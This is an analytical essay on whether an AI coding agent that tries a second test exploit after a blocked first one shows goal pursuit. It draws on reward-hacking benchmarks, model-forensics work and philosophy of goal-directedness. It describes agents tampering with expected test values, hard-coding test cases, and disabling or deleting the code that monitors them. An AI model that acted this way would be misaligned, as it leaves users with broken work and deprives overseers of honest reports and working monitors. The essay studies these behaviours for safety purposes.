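# Rerouting and ordinary search: what it shows when an AI agent tries a second exploit

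## The case to be judged

An AI agent reroutes when it tries a different route to the same outcome after the first has failed or been blocked. An AI agent is an AI model that acts in steps through tools. It runs code or edits files, sees the result, and picks the next step. Agents sometimes take illegitimate shortcuts, and when one fails they sometimes try another. Observers disagree about what the second attempt shows. Some read it as a sign that the agent is pursuing a goal against its user's wishes. Others hold that the agent has only moved on to the next thing it might try, as any problem-solver does, and that we can infer nothing about its aims from this.

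### A locked file

Suppose a user wants a coding agent to repair a function that calculates shipping charges, and tells it to make the project's failing test suite pass. Each automatic test in the suite runs the function on a particular parcel and compares the result with a figure in a file of expected values. The agent makes several attempts to fix the function, but six tests still fail. It then opens the file and tries to overwrite the six expected figures with whatever its faulty function returns, but the file is locked and the operating system blocks the change. The agent goes back to the function and adds a few lines that check whether the parcel is one of those six and, if it is, return the figure from the file without calculating anything. The suite now passes, but a customer with any other parcel may still get a wrong charge.

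Both steps are exploits, meaning actions that satisfy the check on a task without doing the task as the user intended. They are common enough to have names. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, classes the edit as "test-oracle tampering", which covers changes to tests and expected outputs, and the special-case code as "visible-test overfitting". Moving from one to the other takes little ingenuity. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of conduct, the agent works in a directory of four files: the problem, a solution template, the test cases and the script that runs the tests. It can open and change any of them, so writing the answers into the solution, reading them from the test file and editing the tests each take only one step.

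Real agents use both methods. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification and told the agents to put the specification first. They counted every pass as an exploit, since no honest solution could pass. On one set, built from bugs in real software, GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly modified the tests (over 79% of their exploits on that set), while GPT-5 and o3 spread their exploits over four methods, including special-casing, each with a share above 14%. Making the tests read-only worked well against models that relied on editing them, but left special-casing possible. Because these rates come from separate batches of runs, they don't show whether a single agent switches exploits after being blocked. They do establish that the models of 2025 could use both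 exploits, and that which one comes first depends on the model.

A route is a sequence of actions that would bring about a given outcome, here a passing test suite. A candidate is any route the agent might try, legitimate or not, so repairing the function and deleting the six checks are both candidates. Rerouting is moving from one candidate to another, for whatever reason.

It also matters whether the first attempt ended in a failure, a prohibition or a barrier. A failure is a route that did not work, and the agent learns something about the system from it. For example, the agent overwrites the six figures, but the suite reads a copy kept elsewhere and reports the same errors. A prohibition is an instruction not to take the route, so it is evidence of what people want. A barrier is a technical obstacle, such as the lock. It is ambiguous, because somebody may have locked the file to protect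 it or the permissions may be an accident of how the project was set up.

Prohibitions are also limited in scope. All four prompts that Zhong and colleagues compared on their simpler set of tasks told the agent not to modify the tests. In the shipping case, that instruction would forbid the first exploit but not the second. The strictest prompt also told the agent to stop, point out the flawed tests and not shape its code to pass them. GPT-5's rate of exploits on those tasks fell from 92% under looser wording to 1% under the strictest prompt. On the set built from real bugs, a similar tightening lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%.

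### A list or a goal

On the ranked-list explanation, the agent tries candidates in an order set before the first one failed, and it stops when one passes the check. A download script is a simple example. Its programmer gives it the addresses of three mirror sites, which hold copies of the same file on different servers. The script requests the file from site 1, and on any error it tries site 2, then site 3. It does this whether site 1 is down or the user's own connection has dropped, although in the second case the other sites can't help. A language model has no written list like this, but it does have tendencies. From a given point in its transcript, it would edit the expected values in some share of runs and special-case the parcels in some other share. Researchers can estimate those shares by resampling, which means running the model many times from the same point to see how often it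 does each thing. If editing was the most likely option and special-casing the second most likely before the agent encountered the lock, a ranked list is enough to explain what the agent did.

On the goal explanation, the agent represents an outcome and uses the reason its last route failed to work out new ones. For example, a traveller driving to a town across a river might come to a sign that gives the reason the road ahead is closed. If a bridge has collapsed, she drops every route that uses it, including the one she would otherwise have tried next. If there is ice on the high ground, she keeps the bridge and looks for a road along the valley. She may end up on a lane she hadn't considered before she saw the sign. Unlike the script's second request, her second attempt depends on what she learned from the first.

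Both the script and the traveller display equifinality, which Lancaster University's glossary entry *Equifinality* defines as "different means to the same end state". The term also covers reaching the same end from different starting points. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality*, the biologist Hans Driesch took equifinality in living things as evidence for vitalism, the doctrine that natural science cannot explain life, and Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the founder of general systems theory, later argued that it distinguishes organisms from physical devices. Computer models that behave in the same way have since blurred that distinction, and even a script that loops through three mirror sites is enough to blur it. So an agent's reaching a passing test suite by a second route does not by itself show whether the agent was working through a list or pursuing a goal. Philosophers and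 students of animal behaviour still disagree over whether working through a list is itself a way of pursuing a goal.

Neither explanation settles whether the agent has acted against its user. The traveller wrongs nobody by replanning. The shipping agent may represent "a passing suite" as its outcome only because the user asked for one in those words. An agent could also work through a fixed list of tricks without replanning, even though it had every indication that the user would object to each one.

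### Why the answer matters

The dispute matters in practice because of an argument from model forensics, which investigates why a model did something alarming after it has been caught. In *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, researchers imagine an AI company that finds its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused and deleted the code to try to make the system faster, a simple block should be enough, such as a filter that compares each command with a set of text patterns and holds back destructive ones until a user approves. If the model intended subversion, they argue, it will get round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive defences. Aditya and Gerson begin *Why did my model do that* with a similar case, in which an agent has put a bug into the code that monitors it. They also stress that a confused model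 needs a very different fix from a scheming model, which covertly works against its overseers.

The argument can be reversed to treat an agent that goes around a block as the one to worry about, but only if innocent agents seldom do the same. The strength of the evidence depends on the probability that a subverting agent would reroute, divided by the probability that an innocent one would. If those probabilities are a hypothetical 90% and 10%, seeing an agent reroute multiplies the odds of subversion by nine, from 1:20 to 9:20. If innocent agents reroute 60% of the time, the odds rise only to 1.5:20, which is too small a change to justify an alarm.

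There is reason to think that innocent agents reroute quite often. A text filter blocks only certain wording, which leaves other routes open. If a model honestly believes the monitoring code is slowing the system down and cannot delete the file, it may switch the monitor off in a settings file instead, without meaning to evade anyone. Zeal can also lead an agent to reroute. The same forensics post lists ten alarming behaviours for which investigators found benign explanations. In one, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model took overly aggressive actions, by methods the user would not endorse, because it was overzealous about completing the user's task. Such an agent is neither confused in the sense the argument requires nor subverting anyone, but it is the sort of agent that would get past a lock.

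The block in the forensics argument requires a user's approval, whereas the lock in the shipping case is a bare refusal from the operating system. Because the approval requirement gives the agent notice that a person wants a say, rerouting past it is better evidence of subversion than rerouting past the lock. Auditors who deal with cases like the shipping one give rerouting modest weight. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, counts "repeated failed runs followed by a sudden minimal special-case edit" as evidence of intent, but it classes all such evidence from transcripts as "supporting only, never primary".

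### Misalignment and mistake

The forensic researchers ultimately want to know whether a bad action is misalignment or a mistake. They call it misalignment if the AI system knew that the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. They take this distinction from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025). Its example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance.

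The two definitions differ slightly, in that Shah and colleagues measure harm against the developer's intent rather than the user's and use "know" very broadly. For them, a system knows whatever it could in principle predict, including a bias that training has left in it and that it could not put into words. They call such factors intrinsic reasons. Extrinsic reasons lie in surroundings the system had no information about, as when it jokes about death with a user, unaware that the user is at a funeral. If training rewarded the shipping agent for passing tests and left it with a habit of special-casing, its conduct has an intrinsic reason and counts as misalignment for Shah and colleagues, even if the agent never considered that the user would object. In the ordinary sense of knowing, the same conduct could be a mistake. The ordinary sense is more useful here because the dispute over rerouting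 is about what the agent was trying to do, and a definition that counts every trained habit as knowledge gives the same verdict whichever side is right.

Other writers draw the line elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not require knowledge. It counts a system as misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions, so a chatbot that produced threats nobody wanted qualifies. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), on agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, looks for deliberate planning towards the harm in the agent's written reasoning. It excludes cases where the agent made an error while pursuing something harmless, which it classes as general mistakes. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a survey of incidents outside the laboratory, uses a classifier that assumes ordinary error when in doubt. The survey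 also acknowledges that the boundary between poor instruction-following and different goals is blurred, and expects innocent explanations of some behaviours to become less plausible as models become more capable.

In the shipping case, the first act alone could easily have been a mistake. Expected values go out of date and programmers correct them, so an agent that believed the six figures were wrong could have tried to edit them in good faith. But an agent that believed this would be unlikely to write code that returns those same figures. The rerouting is therefore strong evidence against this innocent explanation of the first exploit, and that conclusion requires no view about lists and goals. The rerouting does not rule out a second innocent explanation, that the agent was told to make the suite pass and took this to be the whole job. To tell whether it knew better, a judge would have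 to look at its reasoning, any instructions about the tests, and what it told the user afterwards.

### What a judge has to ask

The first question is whether the agent would have special-cased the six parcels even if it had never been possible to edit the file. If so, the second exploit can be explained by the agent working through a list of options, and the lock only moved it to the next one.

The next question is whether the agent chose its second route because of the reason the first one failed. A lock on one file blocks every route that writes to that file and leaves the others open. An agent that tried the same edit with a different command might only be working down a list. The shipping agent picked a route that the lock does not block. A replanning agent would do the same, but so would an agent working down a list on which special-casing came second. The choice is good evidence of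 replanning only when replanning and following the list would lead to different routes.

Last, was the second route unlike the first, hard to carry out, or disfavoured? A route is disfavoured if the agent would normally rank it low or has been told not to take it. Each of these features gives some reason to doubt that the route was next on a list, though some give better reason than others. An agent may also turn to a difficult or forbidden route simply because it has run out of easier ones.

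The order reflects how directly each answer bears on the dispute and how hard it is to get. To answer the first two questions, a judge needs to rerun the agent with something changed. In *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the forensics post, researchers form hypotheses by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and then test them by altering the environment. Since nobody has independent access to why a model acted, they rely on separate experiments that agree. Rerunning the agent requires at least a saved transcript and a snapshot of the files as they stood, and even these may not be enough if the agent was using live outside services. If nobody kept these records, a judge may have to rely mostly on the character of the second route.

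## Whether trying candidates in turn is already pursuing a goal

Two judges with a complete record of the shipping agent's run could agree that it worked down a list and still disagree about whether it was pursuing a goal. One might hold that trying candidates until one passes a check is all that pursuing a goal means. The other might object that this definition would include a script that tries three download addresses in turn. Rerunning the agent wouldn't settle the matter, because the judges agree about what it did and disagree about what "goal" means. There are good arguments for each meaning.

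### Search with a test at the end

The case for saying that trying candidates in turn is no different from pursuing a goal comes from early AI research. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, Newell and Simon (1976), who had built some of the first problem-solving programs, defined a problem as a test that any solution must pass and a generator that produces possible solutions. A program solves the problem by generating candidates until one passes, a procedure known as generate-and-test. They equated the test with "what we want to do", so the condition for stopping contains the goal. On this account, the shipping agent has a goal as soon as it can tell a passing test suite from a failing one and stops when the suite passes.

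They also had a reason to think every real solver works this way. A solver with limited resources can do only a little at a time, so it has to produce candidates one after another. The best it can do is order them so that genuine solutions are likely to come up early, and they took intelligence in such a system to be "making wise choices of what to do next". They would therefore expect a capable solver to produce a well-ordered list. They meant this to cover people too. Many of the basic mechanisms in their General Problem Solver, a program of about 1957, came from records of people thinking aloud as they worked on problems. Even if the shipping agent's second exploit was only the next candidate, the same is true of much of what a person does with a hard puzzle, and nobody concludes that the person has no goal.

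A more recent definition from AI safety research has the same implication. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on some objective. Learning algorithms qualify because they search through possible settings of a model's parameters, but the models they produce don't necessarily qualify. An image classifier, for example, is trained to make few errors but doesn't in general search for anything when it labels a picture. Training could also produce a network that runs its own search, and the paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer.

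A coding agent as a whole, including its files and test runner, appears to search. It proposes an edit, runs the test suite, sees how many tests fail and proposes another edit. This is true whether it took its second exploit from a list or worked it out after the lock blocked the first. But nobody can tell from a transcript whether the model inside the agent is a mesa-optimizer.

The argument is sound, but Newell and Simon's own example shows its limits. They consider equations of the form AX + B = CX + D. One such equation is 5X + 3 = 2X + 36. One solver substitutes 0, then 1, then 2, and passes the test on its twelfth try, at X = 11. Another compares the equation with the target form, X alone on one side. It subtracts 2X from both sides to remove it from the right, subtracts 3 from both sides to remove it from the left, and then divides by 3. Both solvers have the same test and reach the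 same answer, but only the second chooses each step by looking at the remaining difference, which Newell and Simon call means-ends analysis.

A solver could also fall between these two. It might substitute 0, find that the two sides differ by 33, substitute 1, find that they differ by 30, and jump straight to 11. This solver still guesses and checks, but it uses the errors from its first two guesses to choose the third.

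The dispute over rerouting is about how the solver picks its next candidate. Neither the fact that it has a test for solutions nor the number of attempts it makes shows how it picks. Newell and Simon point out that chess programs of their day sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored over a hundred, and they conclude that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. By the same reasoning, trying nine exploits instead of two does not make an agent more of a planner.

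### Fixed ends and varying means

An older tradition looks for goals in how behaviour changes when it meets an obstacle. In his *Psychology*, William James (1890) contrasted iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they stay pressed against the card and never pass around it. Romeo climbs the wall that separates him from Juliet. Similarly, bubbles rising through water lodge under an upturned jar, while a frog in the same position explores until it finds its way down and out beneath the rim. James summed up the contrast as "the fixed end, the varying means", and he made the pursuit of ends and the choice of means his criterion for the presence of mind.

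One experiment he discusses closely resembles the shipping case. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use its left foot instead. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes took this as proof of purpose. They argued that if the acid merely triggered the right leg, then after the amputation the stump would move through empty air, as sometimes happens, and the left leg would stay still. But if the frog had moved its leg in order to wipe the acid off, it would naturally try something else once the easiest means had failed.

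James reported this argument without endorsing it, and he was right to be careful. It rules out one trigger wired to one barrel. It does not rule out a spinal cord wired to move the right foot first and the left foot if the irritation continues, which would be a ranked list with two entries. (The psychologist Clark Hull later explained the detours of rats by an ordering of this kind.)

E. S. Russell, a Scottish marine biologist, gave a fuller set of signs of goal-directed activity in a 1945 book. *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018) reprints an abridged chapter from it. Action normally stops when an organism reaches the goal and continues when it does not. If one method fails, the organism may use others, or make up for a weak method by relying more on the others. It can reach the same goal in different ways and from different starting points, so the end-state varies less than the method.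 Finally, conditions limit the activity but do not determine it. Russell thought these rules usually held, but not always.

His example of one method giving way to another is *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives attached to a surface in a tube. When an experimenter directs a stream of irritating particles at it, it first bends away, sometimes several times. If the particles keep coming, it briefly reverses the beating of its cilia, the tiny hairs that draw water towards it, which drives the current away. If that fails, it contracts into its tube for about half a minute. When it comes out and meets the particles again, it contracts again instead of going back to bending, and does so repeatedly for ten or fifteen minutes. Finally, it tears itself loose and swims away.

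Russell saw something like a practical judgement in this. A sceptic would see four responses ordered from least to most effort. The order is not quite fixed, since the animal sometimes reverses the current before it bends, and Russell thought this important. But a language model's ranked list would also vary from run to run. Russell acknowledged that persistence can be stereotyped and unintelligent. For example, a pair of sparrows kept rebuilding a nest in the same place in his roof gutter each time it was swept away.

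Philosophers reduced these signs to two conditions, which Tugby (2024) defines clearly in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, that would otherwise divert it from the outcome. According to what Tugby calls the system-property theory, a system that is plastic and persistent with respect to an outcome is directed at it as a goal. By that standard, the download script has a goal as much as the shipping agent does.

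Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned the two conditions into quantities, on the view that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Their measure of persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that go towards the goal, and R is the share of moves that would go towards it by chance. An aimless mover scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. They applied this to *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel with more of an attractive chemical at one end, where R was 0.5. Over most of the channel P was about 0.04, which means that roughly 52% of the moves went the right way.

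Plasticity is Q = 1/S. To find S, Lee and McShea plotted the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance and took the slope of the best-fitting line. Anything that heads straight for its goal has a slope of 1. The bacteria had a slope of 1.401, so each extra unit of starting distance added about 1.4 units of travel, and Q was 0.714. A person feeling with one finger for a heat source hidden under a metal plate had a Q of 0.176. Lee and McShea warn against reading anything into this comparison, since the two set-ups had little in common.

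The metrics need many trajectories, so they can't be calculated from a single second exploit. Lee and McShea also say that no score shows whether a system has a goal, and that anyone using the metrics must know beforehand where the goal is. To measure the bacteria's plasticity, they chose an arbitrary finishing line, and moving it changed the value from 0.714 to 0.502.

The same difficulty would arise with the shipping agent. Special-casing the six parcels reduces the distance to the goal from six to zero if distance is the number of failing tests, but hardly reduces it if distance is the number of parcels in the world that would get a wrong charge. Both calculations are legitimate, and a judge can't determine from them which outcome the agent was after.

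### Marbles, pendulums and attractors

A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and it rolls back if someone pushes it. It is therefore both plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* calls this the equilibrium problem and argues that no amount of extra machinery will solve it.

He considers the proposed repairs in turn, several of them from the philosopher Ernest Nagel or suggested by his work. One requires at least two independent variables to govern the system, but a pendulum hanging from a rubber band meets that condition, because the band's length varies with the temperature while gravity stays the same. Another requires two independent forces that restore the system to its state, but a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it has both. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated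 with one another as well would exclude a real case, the regulation of water in a mammal's blood. The kidneys and the muscles together keep the blood at about 90% water, but each responds to the concentration and not to the other.

Nagel eventually proposed that the system's own structure, and not just the laws of nature, must bring about the balance between disturbance and correction. A governor, for example, regulates a steam engine's speed only while it is connected to the engine. Bedau replies that the marble depends on structure in the same way, since it stops returning to the centre if someone smashes the bowl. He also considers complexity, imagining pendulums hanging from other pendulums, with the length of a rubber band depending on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connection between disturbance and correction is now very indirect, but the system still has no goal. This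 counts against inferring a purpose from an AI agent's long and convoluted series of workarounds.

Bedau argues that equilibrium systems are not goal-directed because they lack value. If an animal had a marble-and-bowl organ that helped it keep its balance, the marble would move exactly as before, but its movement would now benefit the animal, which has interests of its own, and would be part of a goal-directed system. The same holds if a person benefits from using the marble as an instrument.

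This makes exploits hard to judge. An honest repair to the shipping function benefits the user, so it would count as pursuing a goal. Special-casing leaves the user with wrong charges, so it might not count unless the agent had interests of its own that the exploit served. A judge needs to work out what an agent was trying to do when it cheated without first settling whether it has interests. One can accept Bedau's counterexamples without accepting his remedy.

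Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, defends the systems approach by specifying more precisely the kind of stability involved. He interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor of a dynamical system. An attractor is a state, or pattern of states, that a system moves towards from any starting point within a range called the basin of attraction. This explains equifinality, plasticity and persistence together, because the system will return after any disturbance that leaves it within the basin. The far-from-equilibrium condition excludes the marble, which comes to rest at equilibrium, whereas a living cell holds its state only by taking in energy and matter.

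One of Bedau's examples is also a problem for this view, although he uses it for another purpose. The vortex over a bathtub drain needs a continual flow of water to exist, so it seems to be far from equilibrium, but he denies that it has any interests the water could serve. Heylighen could say that a vortex lacks an organism's resilience, but then the difference is one of degree. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, develop a related view in which goals are transient attractors, nested as means to ends. That fits an outcome that matters for the length of one coding task. However, they ground this structure in an organism's maintenance of itself, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be in a coding agent.

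The idea of a basin is still useful to a judge because it draws attention to which disturbances an agent recovers from. An agent that meets a lock may still head for a passing suite by another path, but it may not if it is told to stop and report flawed tests, as with GPT-5 on the simpler tasks of Zhong and colleagues. But an attractor describes only where a system ends up, not how it gets there.

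Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, concludes that behaviour alone falls well short of determining the goal. Tugby repeats the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing comes out. The crouching is consistent with waiting for either a mouse or a bird. Okasha thinks that if goal-directed processes have anything in common, the most promising candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. He does not require this representation to be conscious.

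### Three claims in one word

Someone who says that an agent "has a goal" may mean that it has a test for when to stop, that it represents an outcome and works out from that how to act, or that the outcome it pursues conflicts with what the user wants. Much of the argument about second exploits arises because people show that one of these is true and conclude that another is.

A solver that works through a ranked list must test whether each candidate works, or it would not stop at the one that does. If having such a test is what "goal" means, Newell and Simon argue convincingly that search is the pursuit of a goal. Having a goal in this sense is no cause for alarm, because an agent needs the same kind of test to tell when it has finished a legitimate task.

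Representing an outcome is a stronger condition. Okasha notes that researchers who study animal behaviour use "goal-directed" in this narrower sense, and that their standard example of behaviour that is not goal-directed is an insect flying towards a light, which counts as goal-directed for Nagel. He describes two criteria from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. The first is that the action must depend on whether the animal still wants the outcome. If an experimenter conditions a rat to dislike the food that a lever delivers and the rat still presses the lever, the pressing is a habit. The second is that the action must depend on what actually causes the reward. Okasha finds the second too strict, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn a new causal arrangement.

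A judge could apply the first criterion to the shipping agent. Suppose that, just after the lock, the user writes that the team is about to throw the old tests away and cares only about correct charges. If the agent still special-cases the six parcels, it is behaving like the rat that keeps pressing. If it drops the idea, the result is harder to interpret. The agent may have recognized that passing the tests no longer mattered, or the message may only have changed which candidates it was likely to try, as any new message to a language model can.

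Rerouting is evidence about whether the agent represents an outcome only if the new route depends on why the old one failed, and even then appearances can mislead. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and seem to scan the ground before they set off. But Okasha reports that experiments show the spider is following a rule of thumb about the horizontal lines it sees. He doubts that anyone will find fully explicit criteria for deciding whether an agent has this kind of goal, and expects that some judgement will still be needed.

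Even if the judge could prove that the shipping agent represented an outcome, understood the lock and worked out the special case as a way round it, the outcome might not conflict with the user's wishes. The user told the agent to make the test suite pass, and pursuing that outcome would explain both exploits. An agent that took the instruction literally and thought it was being helpful would have a reason to edit the expected values, and then to special-case the parcels once the file turned out to be locked. So would an agent that knew the user would object but cared only about passing, or one with some further purpose that a passing suite happened to serve. The judge could not tell from rerouting alone which of the three it was dealing with.

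Hubinger and colleagues separate the corresponding questions for trained models, asking under what circumstances a learned algorithm will be an optimizer and, if it is one, what its objective will be. Conflict doesn't require planning either. Tugby cites a remark by the cyberneticists Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that a weapon could be organised so that it seeks out innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. Such a homing device needs feedback but doesn't need to represent alternative ways of reaching its target.

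In the shipping case, the conflict may not lie in the outcome. The user wants the suite to pass as a sign that the charges are right, but the agent's route makes it pass without correcting the charges. Russell observed that an upturned beetle stops struggling when given something to cling to, because it now has what the struggling was for. A similar test could help show whether the agent was working towards correct charges or a passing suite. A judge could rerun the agent from the moment of the lock and have someone else make the suite pass while leaving the function faulty. The agent would still have a reason to continue if it was working towards correct charges, but not if it was working towards a passing suite. But stopping would be consistent with either an honest misunderstanding of the request or indifference to what the user wanted.

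The case is different when the assigned task does not supply the outcome the agent is pursuing. Suppose the shipping agent had tried to disable its monitor, first by deleting the code and then by changing the settings file. The instruction to make the tests pass would not by itself explain either attempt. The agent would have to be pursuing some further outcome, which might still be innocent. But a second attempt at something nobody had asked for would make a slip a less likely explanation, and the judge would have good reason to ask where that outcome had come from.

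## Working out what was next in line

The order in which an agent would have tried its candidates is a matter of fact, even though people may never agree about the word "goal". To find out whether the shipping agent's second exploit was simply next in line, a judge has to know how an agent working down a ranked list would behave. This isn't obvious, because such an agent can look stubborn or even ingenious.

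### Hull's hierarchy of habits

Clark Hull wanted to explain what rats do in mazes without crediting them with plans. *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning* (Hull, 1934) begins with two patterns. One situation may prompt several reactions, which compete because the animal can't perform them all at once. Several situations may also prompt the same reaction. Combining these patterns gives what Hull called a habit family, a set of action sequences that all start from one situation and end in the same act. In his simplest example, a walker on a footpath comes to a pool. She can go round it on the left or the right but not both, and either way brings her back to the path.

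The action sequences in a family differ in strength, and the animal performs the strongest one. Hull made strength depend largely on length, because rats that know two routes to food come to prefer the shorter one, so he roughly ranked sequences by effort. He expected to find such hierarchies beyond movement, wherever more than one sequence of actions leads to the same result. A coding agent with five ways to make a test suite pass would fit that description.

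In the second part of the paper, Hull (1934) added a hypothesis about frustration. Each time something blocks a habit, inhibition builds up and weakens it. Once the habit is weaker than the next strongest one, that one takes over. For example, a rat enters a blind alley that points towards the food. Its tendency to press on through the end wall starts at about 32 units, and its tendency to turn round and leave by a longer way is 14. The rat presses on until inhibition has reduced the first tendency below 14, and then it turns. On later trials the inhibition spreads back along the alley, so the rat turns earlier each time and eventually doesn't go in.

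Hull applied similar arithmetic to a maze in which the rat had to run past a closed door into a dead end and come back, by which time the door was open and led to food. He made up the numbers to show how the mechanism would work. The short path through the door starts with a strength of 8 and the long path with 4. Long training adds 3 units to the long path, while frustration at the closed door takes 4 from the short one. The long path is then stronger, by 7 to 4, and the rat keeps to it even when the door is open. Hull also predicted that a loud buzzer would briefly reverse the order by taking 2 units from the long path and restoring 2 to the short one. He noted that many of his deductions still needed testing.

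In this account, the rat never registers why it could not get through. The barrier weakens the habit the rat was following, and the rat switches to the one that was already next strongest. The same could be true of the shipping agent. When the operating system blocks an edit, the agent becomes less likely to try that edit again, and the option that was already second becomes the most likely.

Hull could even explain why an animal might switch to a route it had never used in that place. In an experiment he discusses, three dogs learned to open a box of food by lifting a latch. The experimenter then turned the box so that the door faced a different corner. After a second turn, a direct path led to the door, but the dogs had learned to go the long way round. The sighted dog took the direct path after its seventh trial. The other two, blind since their first days of life, were still going the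 long way after 44 and 47 trials.

The sighted dog seems to have worked something out, but Hull explained its behavior by habit. He proposed that part of the final response, such as salivating, also comes to occur at the start of the run. There it acts as a stimulus for every habit that has ever ended in that response, including walking straight to things, which the sighted dog had learned elsewhere. If Hull was right, an agent may already know a second exploit that it hasn't yet used on the task. A language model, for example, has almost certainly seen special-casing many times in its training data.

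Hull's account arguably still includes a goal, since he described the anticipated response as the "physical substance of goal or directive ideas". His rats and dogs may have something that stands for the outcome. But the anticipated response calls up every habit in the family, whatever stopped the last one, so the animals don't choose the next route based on why the last one failed, which the goal explanation requires.

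Hull expected a blocked habit to recover after a distraction or with time. If a transcript shows an agent going back to the locked file after an unrelated interruption, when nothing about the lock has changed, the agent is behaving like the rat with the buzzer. It would have less reason to go back if it had drawn a conclusion from the lock. Going back is only weak evidence of a recovered habit, though, because long-running agents often drop or condense the early part of their transcripts and may have lost the record of the refusal.

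### Taking one candidate away

Hull's rat always takes the strongest habit, whereas a language model in the same position does different things on different runs. A prediction about an agent therefore has to be a prediction about probabilities. The usual starting point is a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. As Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, set it out, each option has a positive value v, and the probability of choosing an option is its value divided by the total value of everything on offer:

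P(j) = v(j) / V, where V is the sum of all the values.

If option i is removed and the other values stay the same, the total falls to V − v(i). The new probability of j is v(j) / (V − v(i)), and dividing top and bottom by V gives

new P(j) = P(j) / (1 − P(i)).

Each remaining option's probability grows by the same factor, so the odds between any two stay the same. If a café's customers choose tea twice as often as coffee, they should still do so on a day when the juice has run out.

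For an agent at a fixed point in its transcript, the formula gives the same answer as running the agent many times and discarding the runs that chose i. The formula assumes that an agent whose first choice has failed will behave like the runs that chose something else first.

In this invented example, an agent has to repair a function and could use any of four exploits instead of the honest fix. It can hard-code the expected answers, as the shipping agent did for its six parcels, edit the tests, override the checker that decides whether a test has passed, or look up the answer in a stored solution. The first row below shows what fresh runs choose. The second shows the percentages Luce's rule predicts when hard-coding is removed, and the third converts them into numbers of runs. The last row shows what the agent did next in forty runs where it tried hard-coding first and it failed.

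| | Honest fix | Hard-coded answers | Edited tests | Overridden checker | Looked-up answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh runs | 60% | 20% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| Luce's rule without hard-coding | 75% | – | 15% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Expected in forty runs | 30 | – | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Observed in forty runs | 12 | – | 16 | 8 | 4 |

The rule predicts that 10 of the 40 runs will cheat again, but 28 do. If each run had a 25% chance of turning to another exploit, a result of 28 or more would occur about three times in a billion. Most readers of this table would conclude that the agent is attached to cheating and that a failed exploit makes it look for another.

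### Runs that differ from the start

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the forty runs are only those in which the agent chose to hard-code, not a random sample of its runs. If the agent leans towards exploits from the beginning in some runs, those runs will be over-represented among the forty, and in them the agent will go on cheating when the first exploit fails.

Suppose that, out of 150 fresh runs, 40 consider only exploits and 110 consider every option. Of the 40 exploit-only runs, 20 hard-code, 12 edit the tests, 6 override the checker and 2 look up the answer. Of the 110 open runs, 90 make the honest fix, 10 hard-code, 6 edit the tests, 3 override the checker and 1 looks up the answer. Together, the two groups contain 90 runs that make the honest fix, 30 that hard-code, 18 that edit the tests, 9 that override the checker and 3 that look up the answer. As shares of the 150 runs,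 these totals match the percentages in the first row of the table.

If hard-coding fails in the 30 runs that tried it, the 20 exploit-only runs all turn to another exploit. The other ten are open, and under Luce's rule nine of them turn to the honest fix and one to an exploit. So 21 of the 30 runs (70%) cheat again, the same proportion as 28 out of 40. Every run follows a ranked list, regardless of why hard-coding failed.

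The match at 70% is weak evidence, because choosing suitable sizes for the two groups can produce that figure. The split of the 28 runs among the remaining exploits is a better test. In fresh runs, the agent chooses these exploits in the ratio 12 to 6 to 2, so the rule predicts 16.8 runs that edit the tests, 8.4 that override the checker and 2.8 that look up the answer. The observed counts are 16, 8 and 4, about as close as can be expected from so few runs.

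Runs of the same model on the same task can differ in this way because a language model writes its transcript one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Chance may decide whether the model begins by asking how charges depend on a parcel's weight or what values the tests expect, and the rest of the run follows from that opening.

A list can also keep an agent among exploits in another way. Economists have long known that Luce's rule goes wrong when some options are near-duplicates. In an example Gul and colleagues adapt from the economist Gerard Debreu, a traveller picks a bus over a train 60% of the time, whatever colour the bus is. With three buses of different colours, Luce's rule puts the chance of taking a bus at 82%, but a traveller who doesn't care about colour will still take the train 40% of the time. Gul and colleagues account for this with a model in which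 the chooser first picks an attribute, such as being a bus, and then picks an option that has it.

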